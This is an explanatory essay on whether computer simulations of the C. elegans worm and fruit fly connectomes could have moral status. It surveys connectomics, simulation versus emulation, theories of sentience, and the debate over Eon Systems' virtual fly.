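# The moral status of simulated worms and fruit flies

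## Wiring diagrams, simulated animals and moral status

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or junctions, through which they act on one another. Complete connectomes exist for only a few small animals, including the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*) and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Researchers have turned both maps into working computer programs, some with a virtual body attached. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. Whether such a program could have any moral status depends partly on neuroscience and partly on what it takes to have a mind, which philosophers have long disputed.

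*C. elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long that lives for roughly two weeks. The hermaphrodite has exactly 302 neurons. According to Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, the biologist Sydney Brenner picked the worm in the 1960s because its nervous system was small enough to describe completely, and the mapping then took John White, Eileen Southgate and their colleagues in Cambridge 15 years. Their map, published in 1986, was the first connectome of any animal and included about 5,000 chemical synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), reports that the worm steers towards chemicals and temperatures it prefers, has sleep-like states, and learns to avoid smells it has encountered alongside harm.

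The fly's nervous system is about 500 times larger than the worm's. A fly can see, smell, hear, walk, fly, navigate over distances and form long-term memories. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the brain of one adult female and counted 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. A second map, of a male, covers both the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, and contains 166,700 neurons in total. HHMI Janelia announced this map in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025), and the journal *Cell* published it in September 2026. Earlier maps had treated the brain and cord separately. The combined map lets researchers trace a signal "from eyes to legs in one go", in the words of the neuroscientist Greg Jefferis.

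### From a dead brain to a running program

Making a connectome destroys the brain. Researchers preserve the tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into extremely thin sections and photograph them with an electron microscope, because synapses and the finest branches of neurons are too small for a light microscope. They then follow every branch of every neuron from one image to the next. Southgate and White did this by hand, with fine coloured pens on large paper prints. Software now traces the neurons first and people correct its mistakes, though the work for the male fly still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Other programs find the synapses and predict which chemical each neuron releases, which is a good indication of whether the neuron excites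 or inhibits its neighbours.

The finished map is static. To simulate the brain's activity, modellers first write the map as a matrix, a large table in which the entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses that neuron *j* makes onto neuron *i*, with a minus sign if *j* is inhibitory, so 12 inhibitory synapses appear as −12. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) describes the simplest way to turn this matrix into a simulation, which Philip Shiu and colleagues used in 2024 to model the whole fly brain. Each neuron is modelled as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same threshold, resting voltage and rate of leak. The strength of each connection is *A*<sub>ij</sub> multiplied by a single constant for the whole brain, which the modellers set by trial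 and error.

The program then advances in small time steps. At each step, it moves every neuron's voltage back towards its resting level, adds or subtracts the effect of spikes that have just arrived, and issues a new spike from any neuron that has crossed the threshold. To study the effect of sugar, a modeller switches on the neurons that respond to it and watches which others become active. Much of this is guesswork, because a count of synapses does not determine how strong each one is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Modellers guess these values, borrow them from the literature or fit them to recordings.

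Giving the model a virtual body creates a feedback loop. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the model's sensory neurons. In a living insect, descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. After the model has run for a few milliseconds, the software reads the activity of some of its descending neurons and translates it into movement, which changes what the virtual animal senses next.

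### Simulation and emulation

A simulation is a computer model that reproduces some features of a nervous system and simplifies or omits others. An emulation is a simulation that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain faithfully enough to behave as that brain would in new situations. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of one company's claims about a virtual fly, illustrates the difference with a weather forecast and a program that lets a laptop play old console games. The forecast is useful for a week or so, then diverges from the real weather because it models the atmosphere only coarsely. The game program recreates the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics, so a game runs as it did on the original machine, even in situations nobody tested.

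Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it could not. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy, which matters a great deal when assessing virtual animals that walk and groom convincingly. Zanichelli and colleagues also scored existing brain models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them. Whatever their makers call them, current worm and fly programs are simulations in the sense given here.

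### Sentience and moral status

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Birch (2024) asks the reader to picture a child chasing a ball across a field. Physics describes the motion of both, but only the child has experience, meaning that the chase feels like something to the child. Sentience, in the narrow sense common in animal ethics, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. This quality of feeling good or bad is called valence. Pain, thirst and breathlessness have negative valence, and pleasure has positive valence. An animal could in principle have experience without valence. Birch mentions a speculation by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka that the earliest nervous systems produced a raw feeling with no content, like static on a television. A creature with only this feeling would be conscious, but it would be sentient only if the feeling were pleasant or unpleasant.

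Sentience differs from nociception, which is the detection of damaging stimuli and the reactions to them. A worm that squirms away from a drop of acid shows nociception, but the squirming doesn't show whether the acid hurts the worm, because a simple reflex could produce the same movement. Researchers therefore look for markers, which are behaviours or brain features that they treat as evidence of sentience. The evidence Birch accepts includes sophisticated forms of learning, attention, working memory and planning. For instance, an animal that learns to give up food to avoid a place where it was injured offers better evidence than one that merely flinches. Such evidence is not conclusive, because a sceptic can accept that the behaviour is real and still doubt that the animal feels anything.

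A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Someone who smashes a neighbour's window wrongs only the neighbour, but someone who kicks the neighbour's dog also wrongs the dog, and would do so even if it had no owner. The common explanation is that the dog can suffer, and many people who work on animal ethics think that sentience is enough for some moral status, however simple the animal is in other ways. Kathleen Conlee of the Humane Society of the United States, for example, told Harvard Political Review for *Minds that May Matter*, an article on simulated worms, that any being capable of pain, distress, anxiety or suffering deserves moral consideration. Birch builds his proposals on a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence.

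The main alternatives to this view base moral status on rational agency, on being alive, on having goals or desires whether or not anything feels good or bad, or on consciousness of any kind. If being alive is what counts, a living worm has moral status and no program does, whatever either of them feels. If rational agency is required, neither the worm nor its simulation has moral status. The status of simulated worms and flies is hardest to settle for those who think sentience is enough, and most of the argument about them assumes that it is.

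To say that a being has some moral status means only that what happens to it is a reason for or against doing something, apart from any effect on people. This leaves open whether the interests of a worm or a fly would count a millionth as much as a person's or a tenth as much, and it does not by itself rule out any experiment.

### Why worms and flies

These two animals make good test cases partly because they are small. The wiring of much larger animals is still mostly unknown. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's entire brain. For the worm, researchers have around ten connectomes from different individuals, so they can check one animal's wiring against another's. Small models also need little computing power. A single graphics processor can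 simulate a nervous system on the scale of an insect's, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, so people with no laboratory and no ethics committee can run these simulations.

Whether the living animals are sentient is also uncertain. Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to let them identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He counts adult insects, including fruit flies, as candidates. He places nematode worms, the group that includes *C. elegans*, a step lower, among the "investigation priorities", animals for which the evidence falls short but further research could plausibly change the verdict. A simulation of either animal raises the same doubts, along with others of its own. Birch also warns that emulations of animal brains could be sentient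 without displaying impressive intelligence.

How people judge simulated flies could also set a precedent for simulated mammals. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) names the zebrafish and a portion of the mouse brain among the next subjects for mapping. Eon Systems, the company behind a virtual fly that drew wide attention in March 2026, wants to emulate a whole mouse brain, which has roughly 70 million neurons according to its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross in M2now's *Flies In The Machine*. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and said that nobody knows what its experience is but that the company takes the possibility seriously. Hardly anyone doubts that a living mouse can suffer, so with a simulated mouse only the doubts about the simulation would remain. Someone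 who dismisses the simulated fly because it is only a program must also dismiss a perfect simulation of a mouse, while someone who dismisses it because it leaves out too much biology will have to reconsider each time the models improve.

Gizmodo (2026) reported that within days of the male fly map's publication in September 2026, hobbyists had connected simulations based on it to the video games Doom, Super Mario 64 and Minecraft. Some onlookers worried about torture, and Mineault replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

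### Where the views part

On one view, simulated worms and flies already deserve some moral concern. Its defenders usually give at least some credence to computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for experience on any hardware, and they argue that even a modest chance of sentience calls for some care. Others would reserve concern for a faithful emulation, which they allow might matter, perhaps as much as the animal itself, but they think present simulations leave out too much to be subjects of experience. On the biological view, experience depends on properties of living tissue that a program lacks, so no digital worm or fly could feel anything, however exact the copy.

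People have long argued about whether a simulated animal can feel, with little progress. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad told Harvard Political Review that it cannot, just as a simulated waterfall is not wet. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who by then had argued with Harnad about this for several decades, thought that a sufficiently complex model would be "not importantly different from the real thing".

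Some of the questions that divide the three camps can be at least partly investigated, such as how much of the animal the simulations reproduce, whether they omit anything that feeling requires, and whether living worms and flies feel anything. Even if flies do, it is unclear whether the evidence for that applies to a program whose designers may have chosen the behaviours that look like signs of feeling, or whether a simulated injury-detecting circuit could produce pain on its own. Anyone who thinks simulated animals might feel then has to decide how much they would matter compared with a mouse or a human, and what to do given that a computer can easily make more of them.

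## The case for giving simulated worms and flies some concern now

Few people who would extend moral concern to simulated worms and flies claim to know that these programs feel anything. Most of their arguments come from writing about brain emulations or artificial intelligence (AI) in general, and don't always apply to the cruder simulations that exist today.

### How much a copy has to copy

Computational functionalists think that the right computations are enough for experience. They define a computation as a pattern of cause and effect in which inputs change a system's internal states, and those states determine what it does next. Both neurons and computer chips can carry out such a pattern. If the pattern is all that matters for experience, a program that runs the same pattern as a fly's brain has whatever experiences the fly has.

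It is hard to say when two patterns are the same, because a brain processes information at many scales at once. Birch gives the example of the living worm *C. elegans*, which sweeps its head from side to side as it steers towards an attractive smell. In a single neuron, one part of the axon, the fibre that carries its signals, tracks the position of the head, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the neuron combines the two. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can't do this alone because it has only one voltage, though a modeller might get similar steering from several simple neurons wired together. Whether that program would share the worm's experience of the smell, if the worm has any, depends on the level of detail at which the computations have to match.

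On the most fine-grained view, a simulation must match every algorithm in the brain, including those inside neurons, to be sentient, and present worm and fly simulations don't. At the other extreme, the view Birch calls large-scale computational functionalism requires only the same general type of computation, even if the detailed algorithms and the hardware are very different. One candidate is a global workspace, in which processes for sensing, movement, evaluation and memory compete to get information into a central store, which then broadcasts it widely. Birch finds it reasonable to think that finer details matter too, and to doubt for that reason that AI systems could be sentient. But he considers the large-scale view credible enough that people making decisions about such systems should take it seriously.

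If sentience depends only on the brain's coarse-grained computation, a simulation could leave out most of the brain's chemistry and still feel. But copying the wiring doesn't guarantee that the simulation performs the right computation. The central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, seems to have much the same function as the vertebrate midbrain. One group of theories, which Birch treats as a realistic possibility, holds that this function is enough for a simple form of sentience. A simulation of the whole fly brain includes the wiring of the central complex, but because it uses guessed connection strengths and the same settings for every neuron, nobody knows whether the simulated structure functions like the real one.

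Birch told the 80,000 Hours podcast that artificial sentience might be more likely to come from attempts to emulate an insect's brain than from the most intelligent systems, because the emulation might recreate more of the brain dynamics that matter for sentience.

### Treating the copy like the original

In the same interview, Birch said that the living animal is more likely to be sentient than its software copy. If the main evidence that a simulated fly feels anything is that it copies a fly, then any doubt about the fly's sentience also applies to the copy, which is subject to further doubts about grain and hardware.

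*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat virtual animals. As its author Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and former computational neuroscientist, put it to Gizmodo, it might be best to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental processes as the original. He expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he puts the burden of proof on those who would treat an emulation as a mere object. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. He thinks philosophically useful evidence might arrive only when someone builds a human emulation that can answer questions about what it feels.

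Sandberg's principle applies to emulations, which he defines strictly. Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes his requirement that the software have an internal causal structure "essentially the same as the original brain". No current worm or fly program meets this requirement. Mindplex reports that Eon's virtual fly lacks learning, memory and hormonal changes, and that Sandberg advises the company. The principle could still apply in a weaker form, where the assumption that a copy shares the original's mental life weakens as the copy becomes less accurate. But then someone would have to estimate how likely a poor copy is to feel, instead of relying on a default rule.

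Treating a simulated animal the same as the real one also helps it only if the real one is treated well. Birch makes this point about the philosopher Susan Schneider's proposal to give AI systems that may be conscious the same legal protection as other sentient beings. He notes that in a country where laboratory rats have no legal protection, the AI would have none either. Simulated flies would likewise get no protection wherever laboratory flies have none.

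### Sentience in degrees

Some defenders of concern for simulated animals argue that consciousness comes in degrees. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) compares being conscious to being a table. People apply either word to things that share enough features, and no single feature is decisive. He also argues that if sentience had switched on at some point in evolution, wholly unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child, even though the brains of parents and children differ very little. He concludes that simple programs that do some of what animal minds do are "at least barely sentient" and deserve a tiny amount of moral consideration.

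Tomasik's main examples are reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. He chose them because the dopamine system in animal brains learns in a similar way, and because he thinks reward learning has a lot to do with an agent's wellbeing. His argument applies less well to Eon's simulated fly, which doesn't learn. On his view the fly would probably still score above zero for sensing its surroundings and acting on them, but a simple program that learns from rewards might have a better claim to concern than a copy of a fly's wiring.

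The argument from evolution is also weaker than it looks. Birch describes a position on which a sharp line separates no experience from the faintest possible experience, and everything richer evolved gradually afterwards. The first conscious child would then have had a faint experience that its parents lacked, which is much less strange than a fully conscious child of unconscious parents. But Tomasik also argues that even people who think consciousness is all or nothing should give some probability to simple programs having it. This argument is easier to defend because it needs no theory of partial sentience.

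### The argument from uncertainty

The most careful version of that fallback comes from Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, who argue that AI companies should prepare now for a realistic chance that some of their systems will soon matter morally. They mostly discuss language models. Applied to a simulated fly, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If a being is sentient, its interests count morally for its own sake.
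2. If there is a non-negligible chance that a being is sentient, people whose decisions affect it should give its interests some weight.
3. There is a non-negligible chance that living flies are sentient, that the right computations are enough for sentience, and that a current fly simulation performs enough of them.
4. Therefore, people who run fly simulations should give the simulated fly's interests some weight.

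Premise 1 is popular, but philosophers still dispute it. A related claim is that consciousness is enough for moral status. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) points out that this claim would be false if everything were conscious, as panpsychists believe, and some things had no moral status.

On 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Jeff Sebo defended the low bar in premise 2. He said the right question is whether there is a reasonable, non-negligible chance that a being matters, not whether it definitely or probably does. People already reason this way about other risks. For example, drunk driving is wrong even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone.

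Caution can also do harm. Birch argues that denying the sentience of sentient beings is the worse mistake, because people who make it tend to do those beings terrible harm, while caring for things that feel nothing usually does less damage and is easier to control. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that this depends on how much the beings feel, which nobody knows. They imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour, and ask which choice is the cautious one. Long and colleagues concede that with AI both mistakes could cause grave harm, so "err on the side of caution" is not a sufficient guide.

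Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use the example of a 1% chance of 500 units of harm to show how people can differ over how much to sacrifice for caution. The expected harm is 5 units, so someone who goes by expected value would give up at most 5 units to avoid it, while a strictly precautionary person might give up 10. The two reviewers aren't sure which approach Birch favours. The difference matters little for simulated flies as long as the precautions require little sacrifice. A hobbyist who connects a virtual fly to a video game loses almost nothing by leaving its pain-sensing neurons alone. Cancelling a research project is a much bigger sacrifice and would need a stronger case.

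Premise 3 is the weakest because it depends on several uncertain claims all being true. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 30% chance that flies are sentient. If they are, she gives a 50% chance that computation is enough for sentience, and if it is, a 1% chance that today's simulations perform enough of the right computations. Multiplying these gives 1.5 in a thousand. If she ignores chances below one in a thousand, the simulated fly just qualifies for concern. It would no longer qualify if she halved the last figure to 0.5%, and nobody can estimate that figure to within a factor of two. For a simulated worm, she would probably start from a lower chance that the living animal feels anything.

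A sceptic who rejects premise 3 outright has to be very confident that flies feel nothing, that computation isn't enough, or that present simulations miss something essential. Birch thinks such confidence is rarely justified about theories of consciousness, and he told 80,000 Hours that he gives no single neuroscientific theory more than a 50% chance of being right. The claim that present simulations miss something essential is safer, because it doesn't depend on settling how minds relate to matter.

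### What about thermostats?

If a tiny chance of sentience is enough for moral concern, then thermostats, which detect the temperature and act to correct it, seem to deserve some too. Many people would take that as proof that this threshold is too low.

Tomasik comes close to accepting the conclusion. He imagines a robot that senses light, temperature and its own energy level, and rewards itself for having more of each. The robot broadcasts whichever reward is furthest from its usual level to the rest of its program, which adjusts its behaviour and keeps a record. This roughly fits the description of a global workspace, and Tomasik thinks the robot is marginally sentient, though nowhere near as sentient as a human. He could say the same of a thermostat and add that its interests weigh too little to affect any decision. That position is consistent, but it is little help in deciding how to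 treat simulated flies, because their interests might also be too slight to matter.

People who use a probability threshold can say that a thermostat falls below it. But without an accepted theory of sentience, any probability that a thermostat is sentient is largely a guess, and people could easily pick a number that gives the answer they want.

Birch requires positive evidence before calling something a sentience candidate, though the evidence need not make sentience likely. He says that being unable to rule out sentience is too low a bar, since at present everything would meet it. He imagines someone who warns people never to use antibacterial soap on a Tuesday because it causes the bacteria unbearable pain, but says that Wednesdays are fine. Although nobody can prove this person wrong about bacteria, the advice is unreasonable because nothing supports it over the alternatives.

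This is the best of the three replies, and it excludes thermostats without requiring anyone to quantify their feelings. It also distinguishes the worm from the fly. Birch would not count even a complete emulation of *C. elegans* as a candidate, because the living worm isn't one, but he would count a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect if it showed the same behaviour that made the living insect a candidate.

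Present fly simulations don't pass that test. They can walk, feed and groom, but they can't learn, so they lack much of the behaviour that counts as evidence in living flies. In his book, published before the recent virtual flies appeared, Birch says that no artificial sentience candidates exist yet, and his standard gives little reason to make an exception for these simulations. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that what counts as "realistic" or "rich enough" in his definition is open to dispute, so an advocate could still argue for including them. On the more natural reading, though, today's simulated flies fail the evidence requirement, as thermostats do.

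### Precautions without a ban

Birch thinks it is reckless or negligent to ignore the risk of suffering in beings that do qualify as sentience candidates, even for someone who sincerely believes these beings feel nothing. He thinks people owe them a proportionate response. He would have experts explain the science to panels of randomly chosen citizens, who would then judge possible precautions. The citizens would ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, whether it reduces the risk enough, whether it does more harm than it needs to, and whether it is consistent with their other values and policies. They might reasonably decide to do nothing. Birch says that if dust mites turned out to be sentience candidates, people might find no worthwhile precaution available.

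Jonathan Birch wants regulation to start before the first artificial sentience candidate exists. Under his run-ahead principle, rules should be stricter than current technology alone would justify, because they should also allow for where the technology might credibly go. Legislation is slow, and a company could produce a much better emulation before anyone had discussed what to do about it. Someone who is sure that today's simulated flies feel nothing could still accept this principle, since it requires only that later ones might feel something.

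The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further, calling for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. He fears that people could create suffering beings in vast numbers. Birch takes the proposal seriously but sees two problems with it. One is its scope. Very few researchers believe they are risking creating sentience, so a ban on doing it knowingly would stop almost nothing, while a ban that also covered negligence could take in much of the AI industry. A ban limited to the clearest routes to artificial sentience would cover small simulated nervous systems but miss the large language models that people argue about.

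Birch also worries that a ban would block useful research. Researchers now learn about brains partly by injuring living animals. With a working emulation, they could make far more precise changes in software and might eventually replace many animal experiments. Birch told 80,000 Hours that it would be inconsistent to stop this work for fear of creating sentience while experiments continue on animals that are clearly sentient. He would like to see more brain emulation research.

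Birch proposes licences for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates or whose work carries even a small risk of creating them. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of practice. He suggests the code might require companies to justify their work to an independent panel, immediately publish any behaviour that would count as a marker of sentience in an animal, and disclose how many possible candidates they create. Eon's chief executive says the company takes the possibility of experience in its fly seriously, and under such a code it would have to show an outside panel how it acts on that possibility. The scheme would probably not cover hobbyists who run fly simulations at home, since Birch designed it for companies.

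## The case that only a faithful copy could matter

A common view among neuroscientists and advocates of brain emulation is that a digital fly could be a moral patient but that no existing one is. They accept that a program could have a mind, but think today's models copy too little of the fly. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect a sufficiently detailed emulation of a person to have sensations and a sense of identity, and possibly a claim to human rights. Both work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation but replied sternly to Eon Systems' announcement of its virtual fly in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Eon's critics mostly argue about whether the fly is an upload, meaning an emulation of a particular individual. They say little about its moral status, so their view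 on that has to be partly inferred.

### The guarantee

In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that if modellers emulate a brain by copying its causal mechanisms in the necessary detail, they can trust the copy's behaviour even in situations nobody has tested, because the same mechanisms produce it. He compares this to the program that runs old Nintendo 64 games on a laptop. A weather model doesn't offer the same guarantee, and neither does a simplified fly, which might feed and groom correctly in its makers' tests and then do something no fly would do in a new situation.

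The guarantee covers only behaviour, and it extends to experience only if computational functionalism is true. On that view, a faithful copy feels whatever the fly feels, and nobody has to find out which of the fly's causal workings produce feeling, because the copy has them all. For a rough copy, that question has to be answered, because the parts it leaves out might be the ones that produce feeling.

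Zeleznikow-Johnston calls the "necessary level" an open scientific question, though he doubts that an emulation would have to include every ion channel, a tiny pore that lets charged particles in and out of a neuron. Programmers emulating the Nintendo 64 can ignore its plastic case and the exact voltage in each wire because engineers designed it to follow a fixed set of instructions. Nobody designed the fly's brain, and it has no similar line between what an emulation must copy and what it can leave out.

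Linssen and Koene say that a physical system has no single correct level of description. They compare a brain model to a model of the atmosphere, which can never include every detail but can include enough to be useful. Zeleznikow-Johnston also uses atmosphere models, but as an example of what an emulation is not. If Linssen and Koene are right, fidelity comes in degrees, and modellers have to weigh it against the resources it requires. The guarantee is then of little use until we know how much detail is enough. Finding out requires tests, which can cover only some of the situations a fly might meet.

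### What would count as an uploaded fly

Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks the word "upload" should be as demanding for a fly as it is for a photo, where the file on the computer is the photo. By this standard, an uploaded fly should be able to do everything the original could, for as long as the program runs, and respond to new situations as the original would have. A neuroscientist should be able to find realistic brain activity inside it and run experiments on it whose results hold for living flies.

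The Carboncopies Foundation asks whether the digital fly has the same internal compass as a living one, whether its states change in the same way, and whether it carries a particular fly's memories or synaptic strengths. Mineault explains that the compass is a ring of neurons whose activity moves as the fly turns, which keeps track of its heading. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), hunger, arousal and recent experience all alter how a living fly responds to the same stimulus, and Eon's model largely leaves such states out.

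Carboncopies would score an emulation by how closely it corresponds to the living brain. An ordinary AI program can succeed by getting through a maze quickly by any method, but an emulated fly succeeds only if its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a real fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Behaviour alone is a poor test because a virtual body can produce most of it. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, reports that he and three colleagues got a virtual fly to walk realistically using a worm's connectome.

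The number of neurons is also a poor test. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies. The simple model by Shiu and colleagues, which Eon used, easily meets that threshold.

Linssen and Koene propose a much larger set of tests. Some compare how often neurons in the two networks fire, how long they pause between spikes, how synchronised their firing is, and how they respond to a stimulus. Others compare behaviour. Because Linssen and Koene are writing about people, these include mazes, memory tests, planning puzzles and language tasks. The emulation should match even the original's bad results, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. Linssen and Koene say that a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary to establish fidelity, but not sufficient.

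A fly would need its own versions of these tests. Making a connectome destroys the brain, so researchers would also have to test the fly before killing it or compare the model with typical flies. The second option might work fairly well, because brain wiring is similar from one fly to the next.

Several of these standards have little to do with moral status. A fly's memories matter to whether that particular fly has survived as software. But if flies can feel pain, presumably so could a generic fly without any particular fly's memories, or a fly with a broken compass. Carboncopies says it cares about emotional valence in an emulation, but none of its three questions tests for it. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreement on which capacity gives an upload moral status, and they consider it gravely important to design tests for such capacities.

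### Mineault's denial

Mineault writes that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He bases this partly on how hobbyists' video-game demonstrations work. In one, a fly appears to play the rhythm game Beat Saber. Its creator trained it so heavily on one song that it can't play others, and it makes little use of what it "sees". Other hobbyists train a flexible program on top of the connectome, which makes the connectome almost irrelevant to the result. Mineault also notes that a connectome leaves out synaptic strengths and electrical properties.

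In the Beat Saber example, if the game's images hardly affect the model, then the model isn't perceiving the game, let alone suffering because of it. That is a good answer to the worry that playing the game tortures the fly. It doesn't show that the network feels nothing, since people who are dreaming have experiences that have little to do with their surroundings. Similarly, if an added program plays the game, skilful play is no evidence that the connectome has a mind, but this removes only one reason for thinking it does.

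These gaps are mainly reasons to doubt the model's accuracy. They count against consciousness only if consciousness depends on the missing details, and that claim would need its own evidence. Mineault also says that wiring determines more of what happens in a fly's brain than in the mammalian cortex, where learning plays a larger part. A model built from wiring alone might therefore capture more of a fly than of a mouse. His denial may well be true, but these points don't justify stating it without qualification.

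### A poor copy might still feel

A model that isn't an exact copy of a particular fly could still feel. Every newly hatched fly differs from all the flies researchers have mapped, but nobody concludes from this that it feels nothing. A fly with a brain injury might walk in circles and fail most of the proposed tests, yet keep whatever capacity for pain it had before.

Linssen and Koene worry that low-fidelity emulations of people could be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature. This assumes that a poor copy can still have a mind. If it can, lowering the fidelity might produce a being that suffers more than the original, and a rule that only faithful copies matter would exclude that being from moral concern.

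Defenders of the fidelity view can reply that all the evidence for sentience in flies comes from living flies, and applies to a model only to the extent that the model resembles them. An injured fly has the same kinds of cells and chemistry as a healthy one, and most of the same organisation, whereas a model might have only the wiring. If wiring isn't enough to recreate the organisation that made people suspect that flies feel, the evidence doesn't apply to the model. The model is then no more likely to feel than any other program with 140,000 simple units and 50 million connections, and nobody worries that a weather model of that size has feelings. On this version of the view, poor copies might feel something, but nobody has a good reason to think that they do, which is a weaker claim than Mineault's and much easier to defend.

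How much of the evidence still applies to an imperfect copy depends partly on how well brains tolerate errors. Readers debated this in the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. One pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers remove connections, round off numbers or add noise. Brains evolved to work in noisier conditions than computers do, so an imperfect copy might still behave much like the original. Another reader replied that brains can tolerate small, unrelated errors but not necessarily an error that affects the whole brain in the same way, since even a tiny amount of LSD can push the entire brain into a different state. The first reader answered that LSD also changes the activity of small groups of neurons in a dish, so modellers could catch errors like this by checking their simulations against small samples of tissue.

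Drugs also show that a brain's workings can change with or without a loss of experience. A person on LSD perceives the world very differently but is still conscious, while a general anaesthetic removes consciousness even though it leaves the brain's wiring in place. Knowing that a fly model is inaccurate doesn't tell us which of these cases it resembles more. To find out, researchers would need to know which features of a brain produce feeling, and a faithful copy was appealing because it would make that knowledge unnecessary.

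### Levels of upload

Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, thinks his company's fly already deserves some care. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), he writes that people who build this technology "have to care about the beings" they create, starting "at the smallest scale", and says Eon is working to give the fly a rich environment. He later told The Verge (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026) that he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste. When the reporter raised experts' criticisms, he said that uploading isn't binary and comes in "different levels". The philosopher Tom McClelland similarly told The Verge that Eon had at best uploaded some of the fly's mind and thereby some of the fly.

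Zeleznikow-Johnston objects that if Eon's fly is a partial upload, so is the brain model that Eon borrowed, and so is any computer model that uses data about how neurons connect. The term would no longer distinguish an upload from an ordinary simulation. This is a good reason to use the term more strictly, but it doesn't show that fidelity is all or nothing. Andregg could accept that the earlier models were partial uploads too, though that would make Eon's announcement much less remarkable.

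Even if uploads come in levels, moral status might not track those levels. A model without the fly's visual system would be missing a large part of the brain, but a blind fly can presumably feel as much pain as a sighted one, if flies feel pain at all. Leaving out a much smaller circuit that makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant, if flies have one, might remove all of the fly's moral status, at least for those who think sentience is what counts. A single accuracy score can't distinguish these cases. Andregg gives his fly a score of 91% for "behavior accuracy". Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that "the fly does not fly" and that Eon had not explained the figure.

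Smelling, seeing and tasting need not feel good or bad, so they are not enough for sentience. It is doubtful that Eon's fly even sees, because Eon Systems describes the activity in its visual system as somewhat "decorative", with little influence on what the fly does. A rich environment would do little for a fly that barely responds to what is in front of it and, as Andregg acknowledges, can't form long-term memories.

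More plausibly, the probability of sentience rises as a model improves, though only some improvements should count. Adding the ability to learn should raise it, because sophisticated learning is part of the evidence for sentience in animals, but making the legs move more smoothly should not. Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads. If the framework records whether a model learns, has internal states such as hunger and changes its behaviour after an injury, it could help a regulator decide which projects need precautions, and would be much more useful than a ranking by overall resemblance to a fly.

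### Respect without sentience

The blogger Matt Webb (2026) thinks people should show some restraint even if the simulated fly feels nothing. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, he describes his unease at seeing hobbyists connect the male fly's connectome to video games. He thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient and doesn't imagine a fly trapped in software, but it bothers him that people aren't taking it seriously.

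Part of Webb's reason is that the connectome records the pattern of a living animal's neurons. He believes this pattern captures something essential about the fly, much as a brick wall consists of a pattern as well as bricks and mortar. He also guesses that sentient AI will begin as a very small program that can guide its own learning, and that its designers might base it on a connectome that already works, such as the fly's, though he admits this is highly speculative. He asks what people who show no respect for a fly's connectome will do with one from a cat or a human baby.

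Webb says it would be absurd and inconsistent to stop playing with the simulations when scientists have bred and killed many millions of living fruit flies. Similarly, he eats meat but tries to remain grateful for it. He would like people to start practising respect, gratitude and even forgiveness towards the connectome in very small ways.

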